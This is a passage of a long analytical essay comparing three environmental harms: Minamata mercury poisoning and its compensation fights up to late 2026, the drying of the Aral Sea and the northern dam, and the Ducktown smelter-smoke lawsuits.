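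In the late 1950s, however, officials at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wrote every week to the agency in charge of water quality, demanding that it never ban the waste water. They argued that Japan's economy couldn't grow if a company as big as Chisso had to stop. (Japan had faced a similar choice decades earlier over the Ashio copper mine.) By 1958 Chisso, the prefecture and the national government each knew enough to justify preventing further poisoning, and each could have done so.

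### Cat 400 and the settlement of 1959

The university still had to work out which metal was responsible, and Chisso made this difficult. When researchers asked in 1957 which organic compounds it made, the company mentioned only vinyl chloride, so the researchers concentrated on the wrong process. They had also ruled out mercury early on, assuming that nobody would throw anything so expensive into the sea. On 22 July 1959 they concluded that the poison was organic mercury.

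Chisso and MITI answered that nobody had shown how the inorganic mercury in the plant could become organic mercury, although Chisso's own researcher had shown it eight years earlier. They also asked why no such disease had appeared near similar plants. This was a stronger objection, and it took later research to answer it. The Minamata plant made more acetaldehyde than any other in Japan, its altered process produced more methylmercury per tonne, and the salty water it used at its seaside site helped turn the methylmercury into a form that escaped as vapor and then drained away.

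Hosokawa was by then testing the plant's waste on cats. He gave waste water from the acetaldehyde process to cat number 400 every day for 78 days, and by 7 October 1959 it had developed the disease. When he told the company, it kept the result secret and stopped his experiments. It let him resume in 1960, and more cats fell ill, but he resigned in 1962 without having been able to publish. One cat is weak evidence, and a skeptical manager might fairly have asked for more tests, but it is hard to see an innocent reason for forbidding them.

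In 1962 Jun Ui, a graduate student in engineering, and the photographer Shisei Kuwabara visited a doctor at the plant and noticed a written record of the cat experiments. Kuwabara photographed it while the doctor was out of the room. Hosokawa confirmed that it was genuine, and Ui made the result public in a magazine article. Hosokawa, who had lung cancer, testified for the patients from his hospital bed in 1970, two years after the discharge had ended.

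In November 1959 the public knew only what the university had found. On the 2nd, fishermen from around the Shiranui Sea gathered at the plant to demand that it stop discharging waste, and more than a hundred of them were injured in a clash with police. Within a week, some fifty representatives of 28 local organizations, including the city assembly, the chamber of commerce, the farm cooperatives and labor unions, had asked the governor to keep the plant running. Takamine writes that all the town's dignitaries supported keeping it open except the leaders of the fishing industry.

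The petitioners pointed out that the plant accounted for half of the city's tax revenue of about 180 million yen. The plant also employed at least 3,811 of Minamata's 19,819 workers. Even some patients opposed stopping the discharge.

Takamine asks who would have joined the petition if Chisso had published the cat experiment. Some people surely would have stayed away. But the university had already blamed organic mercury and the plant was under suspicion, and the petitioners still thought closing the drain was the greater danger. Their choice also complicates the theory that people are safer when a company needs them. Chisso needed its workers, who had enough leverage to fight a large pay dispute in 1962 and 1963. But in 1959 the town's unions sided with the company against the fishermen, whom it hardly needed.

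On 12 November a committee advising the health ministry reported that organic mercury caused the disease. The report didn't mention Chisso, because a ministry official had told the committee's representative beforehand not to blame the plant. The next day Hayato Ikeda, the minister in charge of MITI, told the cabinet that it was too early to conclude that the mercury came from Minamata. The government then dissolved the committee without giving a reason.

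MITI ordered Chisso to return the drain to the bay and install treatment equipment before the end of the year. Chisso had the equipment running in December. The equipment removed none of the methylmercury, as Chisso should have known, and the company misled the university's researchers with a fake sample. Most residents believed the discharge would soon be harmless.

The patients settled at the end of December for what Chisso called sympathy money. Adults would receive 100,000 yen a year and children 30,000 yen. The family of someone who had died would receive a single payment of 300,000 yen, worth roughly 2,900 euros in the early 2010s. In return, the patients gave up any further claim, even if Chisso's waste later proved to be the cause of the disease. Chisso had known about cat 400 for more than two months when it agreed to these terms.

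The protests of 1959 won some concessions from Chisso, but the company could move a drain, build a treatment plant that didn't work and pay small sums without changing how it made acetaldehyde. Its output peaked in 1960. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the national and prefectural governments should have restricted the discharge by the end of 1959.

### The quiet years and the second outbreak

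In 1960 the prefecture's laboratory measured the mercury in the hair of 1,645 apparently healthy fishermen. The median in Minamata was 30 parts per million, compared with 2.1 in the city of Kumamoto, and the highest reading was 920. The investigators asked for follow-up studies, but the prefecture stopped the surveys in 1962 and never told the fishermen their results.

Other explanations kept appearing. An executive of the chemical industry's association suggested that the military had dumped explosives in the bay. Members of a committee that Chisso largely paid for argued that the poison came from amines, a group of organic chemicals, and one member suggested that people had been eating rotten fish. The families of Minamata were poor, but they had all the fresh fish they wanted, as any visitor would have seen.

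In 1962 Katsuro Irukayama, a professor at Kumamoto University, extracted a methylmercury compound from the sludge of the acetaldehyde process. This completed the evidence linking the plant to the patients, but no regulator acted. When a newspaper reported the finding in 1963, the dean of Irukayama's medical school, which had begun to accept research money from Chisso, reprimanded him and called the company to apologize.

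Doctors also recognized in 1962 that the poison was reaching babies before birth. Most doctors had believed that the placenta kept poisons out. Of 188 children born between 1955 and 1958 in the three worst areas, 13 (6.9 percent) had severe symptoms resembling cerebral palsy, compared with at most 0.6 percent in Japan as a whole. When mothers had asked for help with medical bills, officials had told them they would have to wait until some of the children had died and been autopsied.

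In 1965 the same disease appeared in another part of Japan, along the Agano River in Niigata. By July of that year doctors had recognized 26 patients, five of whom had died. The number of patients eventually passed 1,500. The source was a plant owned by Showa Denko, the country's second most important producer of acetaldehyde, which used the same process as Chisso. The outbreak disproved the argument that no other plant had caused the disease. A check of similar factories after 1959 might have spared many of the people in Niigata.

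The Niigata victims sued in 1967, two years after the disease was discovered there, whereas the Minamata patients waited until 1969. Most Niigata victims lived downstream of the factory town and didn't depend on Showa Denko for wages, which fits the theory that dependence on the polluter keeps people quiet. But they also had advantages unrelated to their jobs, since scientists already knew the cause and the country was starting to worry about pollution. Niigata's patients later encouraged those in Minamata to sue. By 1969 Japanese courts could waive the heavy filing fees for people who couldn't pay, and they waived them completely for 108 of the 112 people who sued Chisso.

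### Why the discharge stopped in 1968

Chisso stopped making acetaldehyde on 18 May 1968. Just over four months later, on 26 September, the government named waste water from Chisso and Showa Denko as the cause of the disease. *Minamata Disease The History and Measures*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, gives the same order of events in its chronology, and records that Showa Denko had stopped making acetaldehyde in 1965, the year the disease was discovered in Niigata.

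In their history, Yorifuji, Tsuda and Harada write that the discharge ended because the process had become obsolete. Other companies had switched to making their chemicals from petroleum, and Chisso, which had been slower to switch, no longer needed the old process. By September the government could name the company without threatening any output. New evidence doesn't explain the timing, since Irukayama's finding was already six years old and the Niigata outbreak three.

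The case that protest ended the discharge is harder to make. Demonstrations peaked in 1959, and production rose afterward. No court or regulator ordered Chisso to stop, and the Minamata patients sued only after the discharge had ended. The Niigata lawsuit may well explain why the government felt it had to make a statement in 1968. It might also have hurried Chisso's managers, who could see what was coming, but nothing in the published chronology shows that it changed when they stopped.

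If the process had stayed profitable, the courts might still have ended it. Japan passed a Water Pollution Control Law in 1970, and the Niigata plaintiffs won in 1971. After that, Chisso would probably have had to stop or clean up within a few years. The process's obsolescence therefore seems to have ended the discharge perhaps three to five years sooner. Without it, protest would have worked very late, as the plant had already put an estimated 488 tonnes of mercury into the sea by 1968.

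The history also describes the alternative production technology as simple. If it was also cheap in 1959, Chisso's refusal to switch counts against the theory that owners give in early when abatement costs little. But the history gives no figure for the cost of switching at that time, so we can't tell whether Minamata is evidence against the theory.

### Who counts as a victim

After the discharge stopped, the dispute turned to who had the disease. At first few people wanted to be identified as patients, and some residents hid their symptoms because neighbors resented those who received money. By 1969 a screening council had accepted only 89 patients, not counting children poisoned before birth.

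In 1971 the newly formed Environment Agency relaxed the rules for certifying patients. Someone who had clearly eaten contaminated fish and had one of the typical symptoms could now qualify, even if the symptom could have had other causes. On 20 March 1973, the Kumamoto District Court ordered Chisso to compensate the patients who had sued it. The court also invalidated the clause of the 1959 agreement in which patients gave up future claims. Chisso then signed a compensation agreement with the patients, so official certification was now worth having, and applications rose sharply.

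The agency tightened its criteria in 1977 to require a combination of symptoms. Numbness or tingling on both sides of the body was no longer enough by itself. The following year, the authorities decided that Kumamoto Prefecture would issue debt to help Chisso pay compensation. The prefecture's governor also decided who qualified for compensation, so every approval added to the costs of a company that the prefecture was helping to finance.

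The stated standard was generous, since an applicant with at least a 50 percent probability of having the disease was supposed to qualify. Numbness alone could meet it. Suppose 2 in 100 people in an unpolluted town have this numbness, compared with 20 in 100 in an otherwise similar fishing village. Mercury would then account for about 18 of the 20 village cases, so each of those 20 people would have about a 90 percent chance of being a victim. The certification committee instead checked whether an applicant's symptoms matched the textbook picture of severe poisoning, which many milder cases don't fit.

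The strict criteria responded to a real difficulty, since numbness has many causes and paying every numb resident of a large area would mean paying some who were never poisoned. But the committee didn't apply even these criteria consistently. Of 944 people who met them, it had certified 205 by 1981 and only 316 by 1992. Its members didn't examine the applicants themselves, and one patient waited 25 years for a decision.

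In 1985 the Fukuoka High Court held that the criteria should be looser. The agency called in eight specialists, who met for seven hours in private and declared the criteria valid. The Japanese Society of Psychiatry and Neurology later examined the evidence and concluded that neither the criteria nor the specialists' opinion had been based on any. In a criminal case in 1979, a court gave Chisso's former president and the former head of the plant two-year suspended sentences.

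The government preferred to settle with people outside the certification system. In 1995 and 1996, about 10,000 residents received 2.6 million yen each on condition that they drop their lawsuits. They did not become official patients, and neither Chisso nor the state admitted liability. A group in Osaka refused the offer and continued its suit, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held the national and prefectural governments liable. The court also favored looser certification criteria, but the government kept its existing ones. A 2009 law offered 2.1 million yen each to people with numbness who had lived in designated areas during certain years. As of September 2011, Japan had certified 2,273 patients, while several tens of thousands of other people had similar symptoms.

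### Lawsuits and bills up to late 2026

Many of the people the 2009 law did not cover went back to court. In September 2023 the Osaka District Court found that all 128 plaintiffs in one group had the disease and awarded them 2.75 million yen each, AP reported. According to the summary in Kumamoto Prefecture's *ノーモア・ミナマタ近畿第２次国家賠償等請求訴訟大阪地裁判決について* (2023), the court accepted epidemiological evidence linking methylmercury to numbness. It also accepted that the disease could appear long after exposure and affect people from outside the designated areas.

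The state appealed, partly on scientific grounds set out in the Environment Ministry's *ノーモア・ミナマタ訴訟の各地裁判決について* (2024). Some plaintiffs had fallen ill at exposures below the World Health Organization's threshold for nerve damage, or more than ten years after exposure, although the usual delay is about a month and rarely more than a year. These are serious objections to individual claims, but they would be easier to judge if the authorities had followed up the fishermen whose hair they tested in 1960.

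Courts continued to disagree in 2026. In March the Niigata District Court ordered officials there to certify eight people they had turned down. In April the Fukuoka High Court rejected the claims of seven people from the Minamata side, according to a statement published by Pressenza (2026). On 1 October the Osaka District Court ordered Kumamoto to certify a 74-year-old man but denied him damages from the state, Saitama Shimbun's *７４歳男性の水俣病患者認定命じる* (2026) reports. Niigata's prefecture and city appealed against the March ruling, and the first hearing took place on 17 November, according to the same newspaper's *新潟水俣病訴訟、二審開始*.

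Another group from Niigata is suing the state and Showa Denko's successor for damages. The lead plaintiff, Eiichi Minagawa, is 83. The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, reported his testimony of 20 October in *水俣被害者 救済早く* (2026). He grew up eating fish from the Agano, and his hands and feet began to go numb around 1963. He suspected the disease but avoided a diagnosis for nearly fifty years because he feared for the future of his siblings and children. Officials have since refused to certify him more than once, and he is waiting for an answer to his third application.

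Opposition parties have tried to replace the certification system's narrow criteria with a new relief law. They introduced a bill in June 2025, but it died when the prime minister dissolved the lower house in January 2026. They introduced a revised version on 9 July 2026, which also lapsed. Shimbun Akahata's *水俣病 全被害者の救済を* (2026) quotes a sponsor who credits the victims with getting the bill back before parliament.

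The July bill would have set no deadline for applications and freed officials from the 1977 criteria. Anyone who had lived for at least a year in the listed towns before a cutoff date would have counted as having eaten a lot of contaminated fish, though they would still have needed one of the specified symptoms. The state would have paid, but could have charged the polluters, and would have surveyed the health of people who had lived in the affected areas. The Constitutional Democratic Party, one of the sponsors, approved a third bill on 19 November 2026. As of 23 November, the bill had not appeared on parliament's list of bills, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *立憲、水俣病被害者救済の新法案を了承* (2026).

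## The Aral Sea: why the northern part was partly restored and the southern part was not

In 1960 the Aral Sea, between what are now Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the fourth-largest lake in the world. By 2014 it had lost about 90 percent of its area, mainly because the Soviet Union had diverted the two rivers that fed it to grow cotton and other crops. Unlike in Minamata, where the state protected a private company that polluted, a single state controlled the canals, cotton farms and fish canneries around the Aral, so private profit can't explain what happened. The two parts of the sea can also be compared, because a dam completed in 2005 revived part of the northern end while the far larger southern part kept drying.

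### How irrigation dried the sea

The Aral Sea has no outlet, so it loses water almost entirely by evaporation. *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, a 1988 article by the geographer Philip Micklin, gives its water balance for 1926 to 1960. The Amu Darya and Syr Darya rivers delivered 55.2 cubic kilometers of water a year (a cubic kilometer is a billion cubic meters), rain and snow added 8.2, and evaporation removed 64.1. The sea therefore lost only 0.7 cubic kilometers a year from a volume of roughly 1,090.

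Each year, evaporation removed about 0.85 meters more water from the Aral Sea's surface than rain added. A stable lake therefore needed about 0.85 cubic kilometers of river water a year for every 1,000 square kilometers of surface. From 1970 to 1985 the rivers delivered 16.3 cubic kilometers a year, enough for a lake of less than 20,000 square kilometers, but the sea covered 53,660 square kilometers on average. It lost 33.3 cubic kilometers of water a year. A smaller lake loses less water to evaporation, but the Aral had to lose most of its surface before this could slow the shrinkage much. The salt stayed behind, so the remaining water grew saltier.

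People had irrigated this basin for some 3,000 years, and by 1960 they were watering 5 million hectares without measurably reducing the flow into the sea. Irrigation consumed about 40 cubic kilometers a year, but it also weakened the spring floods, so the rivers lost less water to the marshes and thickets of their deltas. Those savings ran out in the 1960s. New canals carried water far into the desert, where much of it soaked into dry soil or evaporated. The 1,300-kilometer Karakum Canal alone took 225 cubic kilometers from the Amu Darya between 1956 and 1986. Micklin (1991), in *The Water Management Crisis in Soviet Central Asia*, estimates that irrigated land grew by half in three decades while the water it consumed more than doubled, to over 90 cubic kilometers a year. Dry years in the 1970s made things worse.

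In the table below, the figures for the sea come from *The Aral Sea* (Micklin, Aladin and colleagues, 2020). The irrigation figures come from Micklin's *Irrigation in the Aral Sea Basin* and his earlier estimates.

| Year | Area of the sea (km²) | Volume (km³) | Salinity (grams per liter) | Irrigated land in the basin (million hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67,500 | 1,089 | 10 | 5 |
| 1971 | 60,200 | 925 | 12 | – |
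| 1976 | 55,700 | 763 | 14 | 6 to 6.5 (in 1980) |
| 1989 | 39,700 | 364 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 2009 | 7,100 | 83 | over 100 in the west | 8.1 (in 2010) |
| 2018 | 9,700 | 79 | 7 in the north, over 150 in the west | – |

(The area rose between 2009 and 2018 partly because the very shallow eastern basin fills and dries with the seasons.)

Cotton output is harder to trace over these decades, because Uzbek officials padded their harvest reports until a scandal exposed them in the 1980s. In 1986 the Soviet Union harvested 8.2 million tonnes of raw cotton, about 90 percent of it in Central Asia, and exported 27 percent of the processed fiber. Any plan to save the sea had to compete with the economic benefits of irrigation. According to Micklin, the expansion of irrigation since 1960 had more than doubled the region's farm output and, with the industries around it, created 3 million jobs.

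### What the planners knew

Soviet planners expected the sea to shrink. Micklin writes that when they planned the expansion of irrigation in the 1950s and 1960s, a number of experts compared the gains from crops with the tangible economic benefits of the sea. They calculated that a cubic meter of river water would be worth far more on a field than in the Aral, and they regarded the sea's reduction to a small briny lake as both desirable and inevitable. According to Micklin and colleagues, fisheries experts prepared for this by introducing new species from the 1950s, hoping to have salt-tolerant ones in place before the native fish died out.

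The planners were much less accurate about the side effects. Some claimed that the sea hardly affected the climate beyond its shore. They also predicted that a hard crust of common salt would form on the exposed bottom and keep the more harmful salts from blowing away, and a few thought farmers could plant crops there. A few scientists warned of serious harm, but the planners ignored them. The crust didn't form. The growing season in the northern Amu Darya delta shortened by about ten days, which forced cotton plantations to switch to rice.

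The loss of the fishery was planned, while planners had heard about the harm from dust and dismissed it. In 1976 the government made the Aral a subject of national research, and scientists soon published accounts of many of the consequences and called for action. The diversions continued, so from then on the harm was tolerated.

Because the Soviet state bore the loss of its own fish, it had more reason to limit the damage than a smelter whose smoke falls on somebody else's crops. Its planners counted the lost fish but gave little weight to losses that fell on people. A 1983 evaluation put yearly damage along the lower Amu Darya at 92.6 million rubles, with 42 percent of it in agriculture, 31 percent in fisheries, and only 6 percent in living and working conditions.

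Even a fuller count might have favored irrigation. One popular article put annual losses for the whole Aral region at 1.5 to 2 billion rubles, without explaining the figure. Annual farm output in Central Asia had grown by 8.6 billion rubles since 1960, before subtracting production costs. The planners may have been right that the water was worth more on the fields, but nobody had asked the fishing towns whether they would give up the sea.

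### What residents lost

In 1957 fishermen landed 48,000 tonnes of fish from the Aral. By the early 1980s the commercial catch was zero, and some 60,000 jobs in fishing and related work had gone. The canneries at Aralsk in the north and Muynak in the south were now tens of kilometers from the shore. They barely survived, processing frozen fish from as far away as the Atlantic and Pacific. Over a few years in the 1980s, more than 40,000 people left the shoreline districts of Kyzylorda, the Kazakh province to the north and east of the sea.

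Drinking water also got worse. The rivers carried less water and more salt and pollution, and wells dried up as the water table fell. In the late 1980s the state was building a 200-kilometer pipeline to bring clean water to Nukus, the capital of Karakalpakstan. Karakalpakstan is the autonomous republic within Uzbekistan that includes the Amu Darya delta and the southern shore.

Soviet cosmonauts first spotted large dust storms blowing off the exposed seabed in 1975, and scientists had confirmed 29 in satellite images by 1981. Most blew dust over the Amu Darya delta. Estimates of how much salt and dust the wind moved ranged from 13 to 231 million tonnes a year. Micklin thought field measurements supported the lower end of that range and cited about 43 million.

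The evidence on health is weaker than the Aral's reputation suggests. *Lakes Drying and Their Adverse Effects on Human Health*, a systematic review, lists tuberculosis, asthma, kidney and liver diseases, cancers, typhoid and hepatitis among the illnesses common around the sea. But we can't tell from such a list which illnesses would have been rarer if the sea had stayed full.

Two studies in Karakalpakstan examined residents' health, and *The Disappearing Lake*, a history of drought at California's Salton Sea, summarizes both. Bennion and colleagues measured dust within 5 kilometers of the people they studied and tested how much air children could blow out in one second. They found some sign of weaker lungs where there was more dust, but no statistically significant relationship. Crighton and colleagues found that many adults rated their own health as poor, especially those who worried about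 the environment. They took no environmental measurements, and people who worry may rate their health as worse than it is.

Poverty could explain part of the illness. Collective farmers in rural Uzbekistan, including those far from the sea, ate only 14 percent of the meat needed for good health by Soviet standards. Pesticides could explain more of it. *Organochlorine Pesticides and Salinity in Karakalpakstan, Uzbekistan* reports that DDT, lindane and aldrin from Soviet cotton fields persist in the soil and water at alarming concentrations. Some pollution is unrelated to the sea or cotton. *The Health Status of the Reproductive System in Women*, a study of Kyzylorda, cites soil measurements in which lead levels fell with distance from a factory.

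The link between bad drinking water and intestinal illness seems the best supported, since doctors know how dirty water makes people sick. The loss of fish clearly took away a major source of protein. Dust probably harms the lungs, but the local evidence is limited. Throat cancer rose along the lower rivers, and Soviet writers blamed the water, but poverty, pesticides and dust are hard to rule out. These distinctions matter a great deal for deciding what the dry seabed did to people, but less for deciding whether the cotton program harmed them, because the pesticides were part of that program.

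### Silence, and then glasnost

Before the mid-1980s, residents had almost no means of objecting. They couldn't vote the government out or sue the ministry of water management in an independent court. Scientists discussed the problem in journals, but the popular press gave it little attention, which Micklin calls standard Soviet procedure for bad news. Even people who could see the shoreline retreating couldn't easily learn that planners had expected this all along.

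That changed after 1986 under glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of more open discussion. The writers' union of Uzbekistan formed a committee to save the Aral in 1987 and raised money with a telethon. In the autumn of 1988, two literary journals led writers, journalists and scientists on a 13,000-kilometer expedition through the region. A government commission reported in September 1988, and within weeks a decree set a minimum flow into the sea of 8.7 cubic kilometers of water a year by 1990, rising to 20 or 21 by 2005. The decree also barred, from 1991, large new irrigation systems that drew on the two rivers.

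The promise was too small to stop the shrinkage, since holding the sea at its 1987 size would have taken about 30 cubic kilometers of water a year. Officials also failed to keep the promise. The expedition found that they weren't carrying out an existing program to cut cotton planting. In June 1989 the Karakalpak writer Tulepbergen Kaipbergenov told the Congress of People's Deputies that not one drop of river water had reached the Aral in the first five months of the year. The estimated inflow for all of 1989 was 4 to 6 cubic kilometers.

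Glasnost helped residents more when the help required little water from the fields. Between 1988 and early 1991 the state laid 1,900 kilometers of water pipes, installed desalination equipment for 580,000 people and built hospitals with 2,200 beds. These measures reduced the harm from diverting water but did not reduce the amount diverted, and the Soviet parliament itself called the effort insufficient.

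The residents' most powerful allies also had other aims. Central Asian leaders complained loudly about the Aral, but many of them wanted a 2,500-kilometer canal from the rivers of Siberia, which would have supplied the sea without any cut in irrigation. Gorbachev's government had halted that project in August 1986. It considered the canal a poor investment, and a group of Russian writers had campaigned against the damage it would do in the north. The writers had an easier task than the Aral's defenders because they were opposing a canal that nobody had yet built, while the defenders were asking for water that millions of people already used.

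### Why independence did not end the diversion

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Moscow could no longer order Central Asia to grow cotton. But the new countries inherited the canals, irrigation supported over 90 percent of the region's crop production, and the population had been growing by about 2.5 percent a year. Micklin finds that after independence the irrigated area grew slightly and water withdrawals fell somewhat, but far too little to refill the sea.

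The rivers now crossed international borders. If one country used less water, a neighbor downstream might take the savings before they reached the Aral. Five governments joined a regional project meant to reduce withdrawals, but it failed to do so, according to the completion report in IW:LEARN's *Aral Sea Water and Environmental Management Project* (2004). The report also says that a manager based in Uzbekistan dominated the project and that the other countries had too little say.

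Some of the people harmed by the diversion also relied on it. In the late 1970s, farms along the lower Amu Darya withdrew 39,700 cubic meters of water per hectare, the highest rate in the basin. A family in Karakalpakstan might have had one member who had lost a job at the cannery and another who worked in an irrigated field. Like the townspeople of Minamata who petitioned to keep Chisso running, such families stood to lose income if the activity that harmed them stopped.

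### A dam in the north

The falling water split the Aral in two between 1987 and 1989. The Syr Darya fed the small northern sea and the Amu Darya the large southern one. Some of the northern water drained south through a channel, so local authorities blocked the channel with an earthen dike in 1992. The dike broke several times, and they repaired it each time. It raised the northern sea to more than 43 meters above the level of the Baltic, the usual reference point, but a windstorm destroyed the dike in April 1999 and two people died.

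Kazakhstan and the World Bank then paid for a proper barrier, the Kok-Aral dam, a 13-kilometer earthen dike with concrete gates. Builders started in 2003 and finished in August 2005. Micklin and colleagues put the cost of the dam at $23.2 million and the cost of the whole project, including works along the Syr Darya, at $85.8 million. The World Bank lent $64.5 million of the total and Kazakhstan paid the rest.

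The northern sea reached its planned level of 42 meters by early 2006, a rise of 4 meters according to the World Bank's *Results Briefs*. Its salinity fell from 30 grams per liter in 1989 to 7 in 2018, and native fish returned from the river. The catch rose from 695 tonnes in 2005 to 6,000 in 2016. UzDaily gives a much lower starting point, 52 tons in 2004, so the size of the increase depends on the source. By either count the recovery was real, but it was small compared with the loss. In 2018 the northern sea covered 3,412 square kilometers, a little over half its area in 1960 and about 5 percent of the original Aral.

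The dam did not require any farmer to give up water. Holding the northern sea at 42 meters takes about 3.24 cubic kilometers a year, and the Syr Darya delivered an average of 5.9 between 1992 and 2016. The dam only had to keep enough of that water from flowing south.

The south has no such surplus. Refilling the entire Aral would take 56 cubic kilometers of river water a year, but from 1992 to 2011 the two rivers brought only 8.8 a year. The shortfall of 47 cubic kilometers is more than half of what irrigation in the basin consumed in 1980. Micklin and colleagues consider cutting irrigation by that much improbable, if not impossible, any time soon, and they calculate that even with enough water the sea would take more than a century to refill.

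A more modest option is to save the deep western basin of the southern sea, which would take about 12.5 cubic kilometers of water a year in the lower Amu Darya, compared with a recent average of 5.4. The extra 7 cubic kilometers equal about 8 percent of what irrigation consumed in 1980. Micklin and colleagues think realistic improvements to canals and fields could supply this water, though probably at a higher cost than the northern project. Saving the basin would also complicate exploration for oil and gas on the dry seabed. IW:LEARN reports that Uzbekistan has instead restored wetlands in the Amu Darya delta, which help wildlife and fisheries but don't bring back the sea. Part of the southern sea could therefore recover without the region giving up irrigation, although restoring the whole sea would require roughly that.

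The north's recovery isn't secure either. Micklin and colleagues estimated that the northern sea held 28.8 cubic kilometers of water in 2018. UZ24's *Shimoliy Orolga suv qaytmoqda* (2026) gives 18.9 for 2022 and 23.4 for August 2026. Unless the two sources measured volume differently, the sea lost a lot of water before 2022 and has regained only part of it. Li (2026), in *Северный Арал получил около 1,2 млрд кубометров воды с октября 2025 года*, reports that the sea received about 1.2 cubic kilometers between October 2025 and August 2026, far less than the 3.24 a year it needs to stay at 42 meters.

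Kazakhstan signed an agreement with Uzbekistan in 2025 on managing the rivers they share. It also plans to rebuild the dam and raise the northern sea's volume to 34 cubic kilometers. The World Bank's *North Aral Sea Development and Revitalization Project* (2019) proposed a $190 million follow-up project on the northern sea and the Syr Darya. A bigger dam can hold more water, but people upstream have to let that water through, so the next stage may be a harder test of Kazakhstan's commitment than the first.

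The eastern basin of the southern sea dried out completely in the summer of 2014, probably for the first time in 600 years. The Amu Darya now ends in a lagoon 27 kilometers from the former port of Muynak. A satellite image from August 2026 shows little left of the southern sea except a strip of water along its western side.

### Cost, cotton or political weight

Cost best explains why the north was partly restored and the south was not, if it includes the value of the water as well as the price of construction. The north had a river with water to spare, and engineers could close the gap there with a 13-kilometer dike. In the south, a Soviet plan to protect just the Amu Darya delta called for a 225-kilometer dike. This fits the idea that cheap abatement, one of the five conditions, helps residents. But a low price didn't bring quick action. Although the 1992 dike had shown that the approach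 worked, a lasting dam took 13 more years and a foreign lender.

Cotton revenue also fits the contrast between north and south. In 1986 Uzbekistan grew 61 percent of the Soviet Union's cotton, while the main Kazakh cotton province grew 4 percent, so Uzbekistan had far more to lose from using less water. But this is a weak test, because Kazakhstan didn't have to give up any cotton to save the north, and we don't know whether it would have. Uzbekistan has passed up even the modest plan for the western basin, which is better evidence. Revenue is probably only part of the reason, because people also depend on the same water for food and work, and even a government with no interest in cotton money would hesitate to take that water away.

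There is less evidence that the northern residents succeeded because they had more political influence. Kyzylorda in the north and Karakalpakstan in the south each have about 5% of their country's population. Local authorities in the north deserve credit for the first dike, but they could build it without taking water from anyone upstream.

Karakalpakstan has also forced a concession from the government. In July 2022 large crowds in Nukus protested against constitutional amendments that would have removed the republic's right to hold a referendum on leaving Uzbekistan. Security forces put down the protests and at least 21 people died, but President Shavkat Mirziyoyev dropped the amendments. The protesters were defending their republic's legal status, which the government could preserve at little sacrifice. If they had demanded the return of the Amu Darya, he could have agreed only by taking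 water from upstream farmers, who far outnumber the people around the sea.

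## Smelter smoke in court: Ducktown, Ashio and Trail

Farmers around the copper smelters at Ducktown, Tennessee, got a court to decide, while the harm was still going on, whether it should stop. The patients at Minamata and the fishing towns on the Aral Sea never did. The farmers lost in 1904, but three years later the neighboring state of Georgia won a case against the same two companies over smoke from the same smelters. Comparing the two judgments is close to an experiment on whether it matters who complains, although other things also changed between them.

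Ducktown lies in a mountain basin where Tennessee, Georgia and North Carolina meet. Its ore was roughly a fifth to a quarter sulfur. To remove the sulfur, the companies used to pile broken ore on layers of wood and burn the heaps in the open. This released sulfur dioxide, which kills plants and collected in the basin on still days. *Ducktown Smoke*, Maysilles's history of the litigation, describes more than thirty square miles of bare red gullies in a region that gets sixty inches of rain a year. Loggers had cut the forest for fuel, and the smoke kept it from growing back.

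The farmers began suing in the 1890s, and at first the law favored them. In 1900 the state's highest court held that the smoke was a nuisance, the legal term for an activity that spoils a neighbor's use of land. Under the traditional rule, a company that caused a nuisance owed damages however useful its business was. The companies' lawyers also turned to the legislature, and one of them, P. B. Mayfield, drafted a bill directing courts to use "sound discretion" in deciding whether to order a nuisance stopped. An attempt in 1899 failed. In 1901 the companies had a legislator from Memphis, more than 300 miles from the smelters, introduce the bill to hide their involvement, and it passed.

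### The sums the Tennessee court weighed

In *Madison v. Ducktown Sulphur, Copper & Iron Co* (1904), the Tennessee Supreme Court decided three of the farmers' suits together. A lower appeals court had voted two to one to grant most of the farmers permanent injunctions. The Supreme Court accepted that the smoke had damaged their crops and timber, and that it gave the wife of one farmer, Isaac Farner, a cough and headaches. It then considered what losses an injunction would cause.

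The farmers' land was worth less than $1,000 in total, and one 80-acre farm was assessed at $80. The two companies' property was worth nearly $2 million, about half of the county's taxable value. They employed about 2,400 people in a district whose population had grown from 200 before the mines to about 12,000. The court also accepted a finding that open heaps were the only known way to treat this ore, so an injunction would have shut the companies' operations down.

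The court therefore refused to stop the smoke. It left the farmers with damages, which it called a matter of absolute right, and made the companies post bonds to guarantee payment. The court also thought some farmers had waited too long, because they had put up with one company's smoke for ten years while it spent several hundred thousand dollars on its plant. The judges treated the 1901 act as state policy, although a lawyer for one of the defendants had written it. Maysilles thinks precedent influenced them more than politics did, since courts elsewhere were already weighing economic consequences in such cases.

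The decision can reasonably be defended. Closure would have taken wages and homes from thousands of people, most of whom had done the farmers no wrong. Many farmers also sold food to the miners. But the court weighed the livelihoods of everyone who depended on the companies against only the land of the few farmers who had sued. Maysilles estimates that landowners filed about 200 suits over twenty-five years. In 1910 some 200 people sued together, hoping their combined property, which they valued at $300,000, would tip the balance. The local court dismissed their case against the larger company within months.

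The finding that there was no other method was also out of date. Earlier in 1904 the companies had been abandoning the open heaps and had agreed in a separate case not to return to them. They were switching to pyritic smelting, which burns off the ore's sulfur inside a furnace. This still produced sulfur dioxide, but the gas now went up a flue, where it could be captured. The Tennessee judges relied on facts the lower court had found, which may be why they missed the change. Once another method existed, the useful comparison was between the damage and the cost of reducing the smoke, since the value of the whole industry mattered only if the alternative was closure.

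### What the damages amounted to

After 1904, most farmers could only sue for money. Jury awards usually ran from $50 to $300, at a time when a miner earned about a dollar a day, and winning one could take years. James Parks, a former local judge who now worked for one of the companies, described his aim as "keeping a blocked docket". When farmers sued both companies together, because nobody could tell whose smoke had killed the apples, the companies won a ruling that each farmer had to sue them separately, which doubled the number of cases in a court already far behind.

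An award also covered only past damage, so a farmer whose crops died again had to sue again. James Parker, whose timber was nearly all dead, offered in 1908 to settle with both companies for $112 and give them a permanent right to send smoke over his land. The companies came to treat ordinary awards as a cost of doing business, much as a Coasean analysis of damages would predict. Timber owners could win far more, and one estate got $32,371 in 1911, but Maysilles finds that large awards were too rare to change how the smelters operated.

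Some farmers had worked for the companies or sold them supplies. J. H. Barnes, who lived two miles from the burning heaps, had a contract to supply wood until the company ended it. He admitted that he might not have sued if the work had continued.

### Why Georgia could demand more

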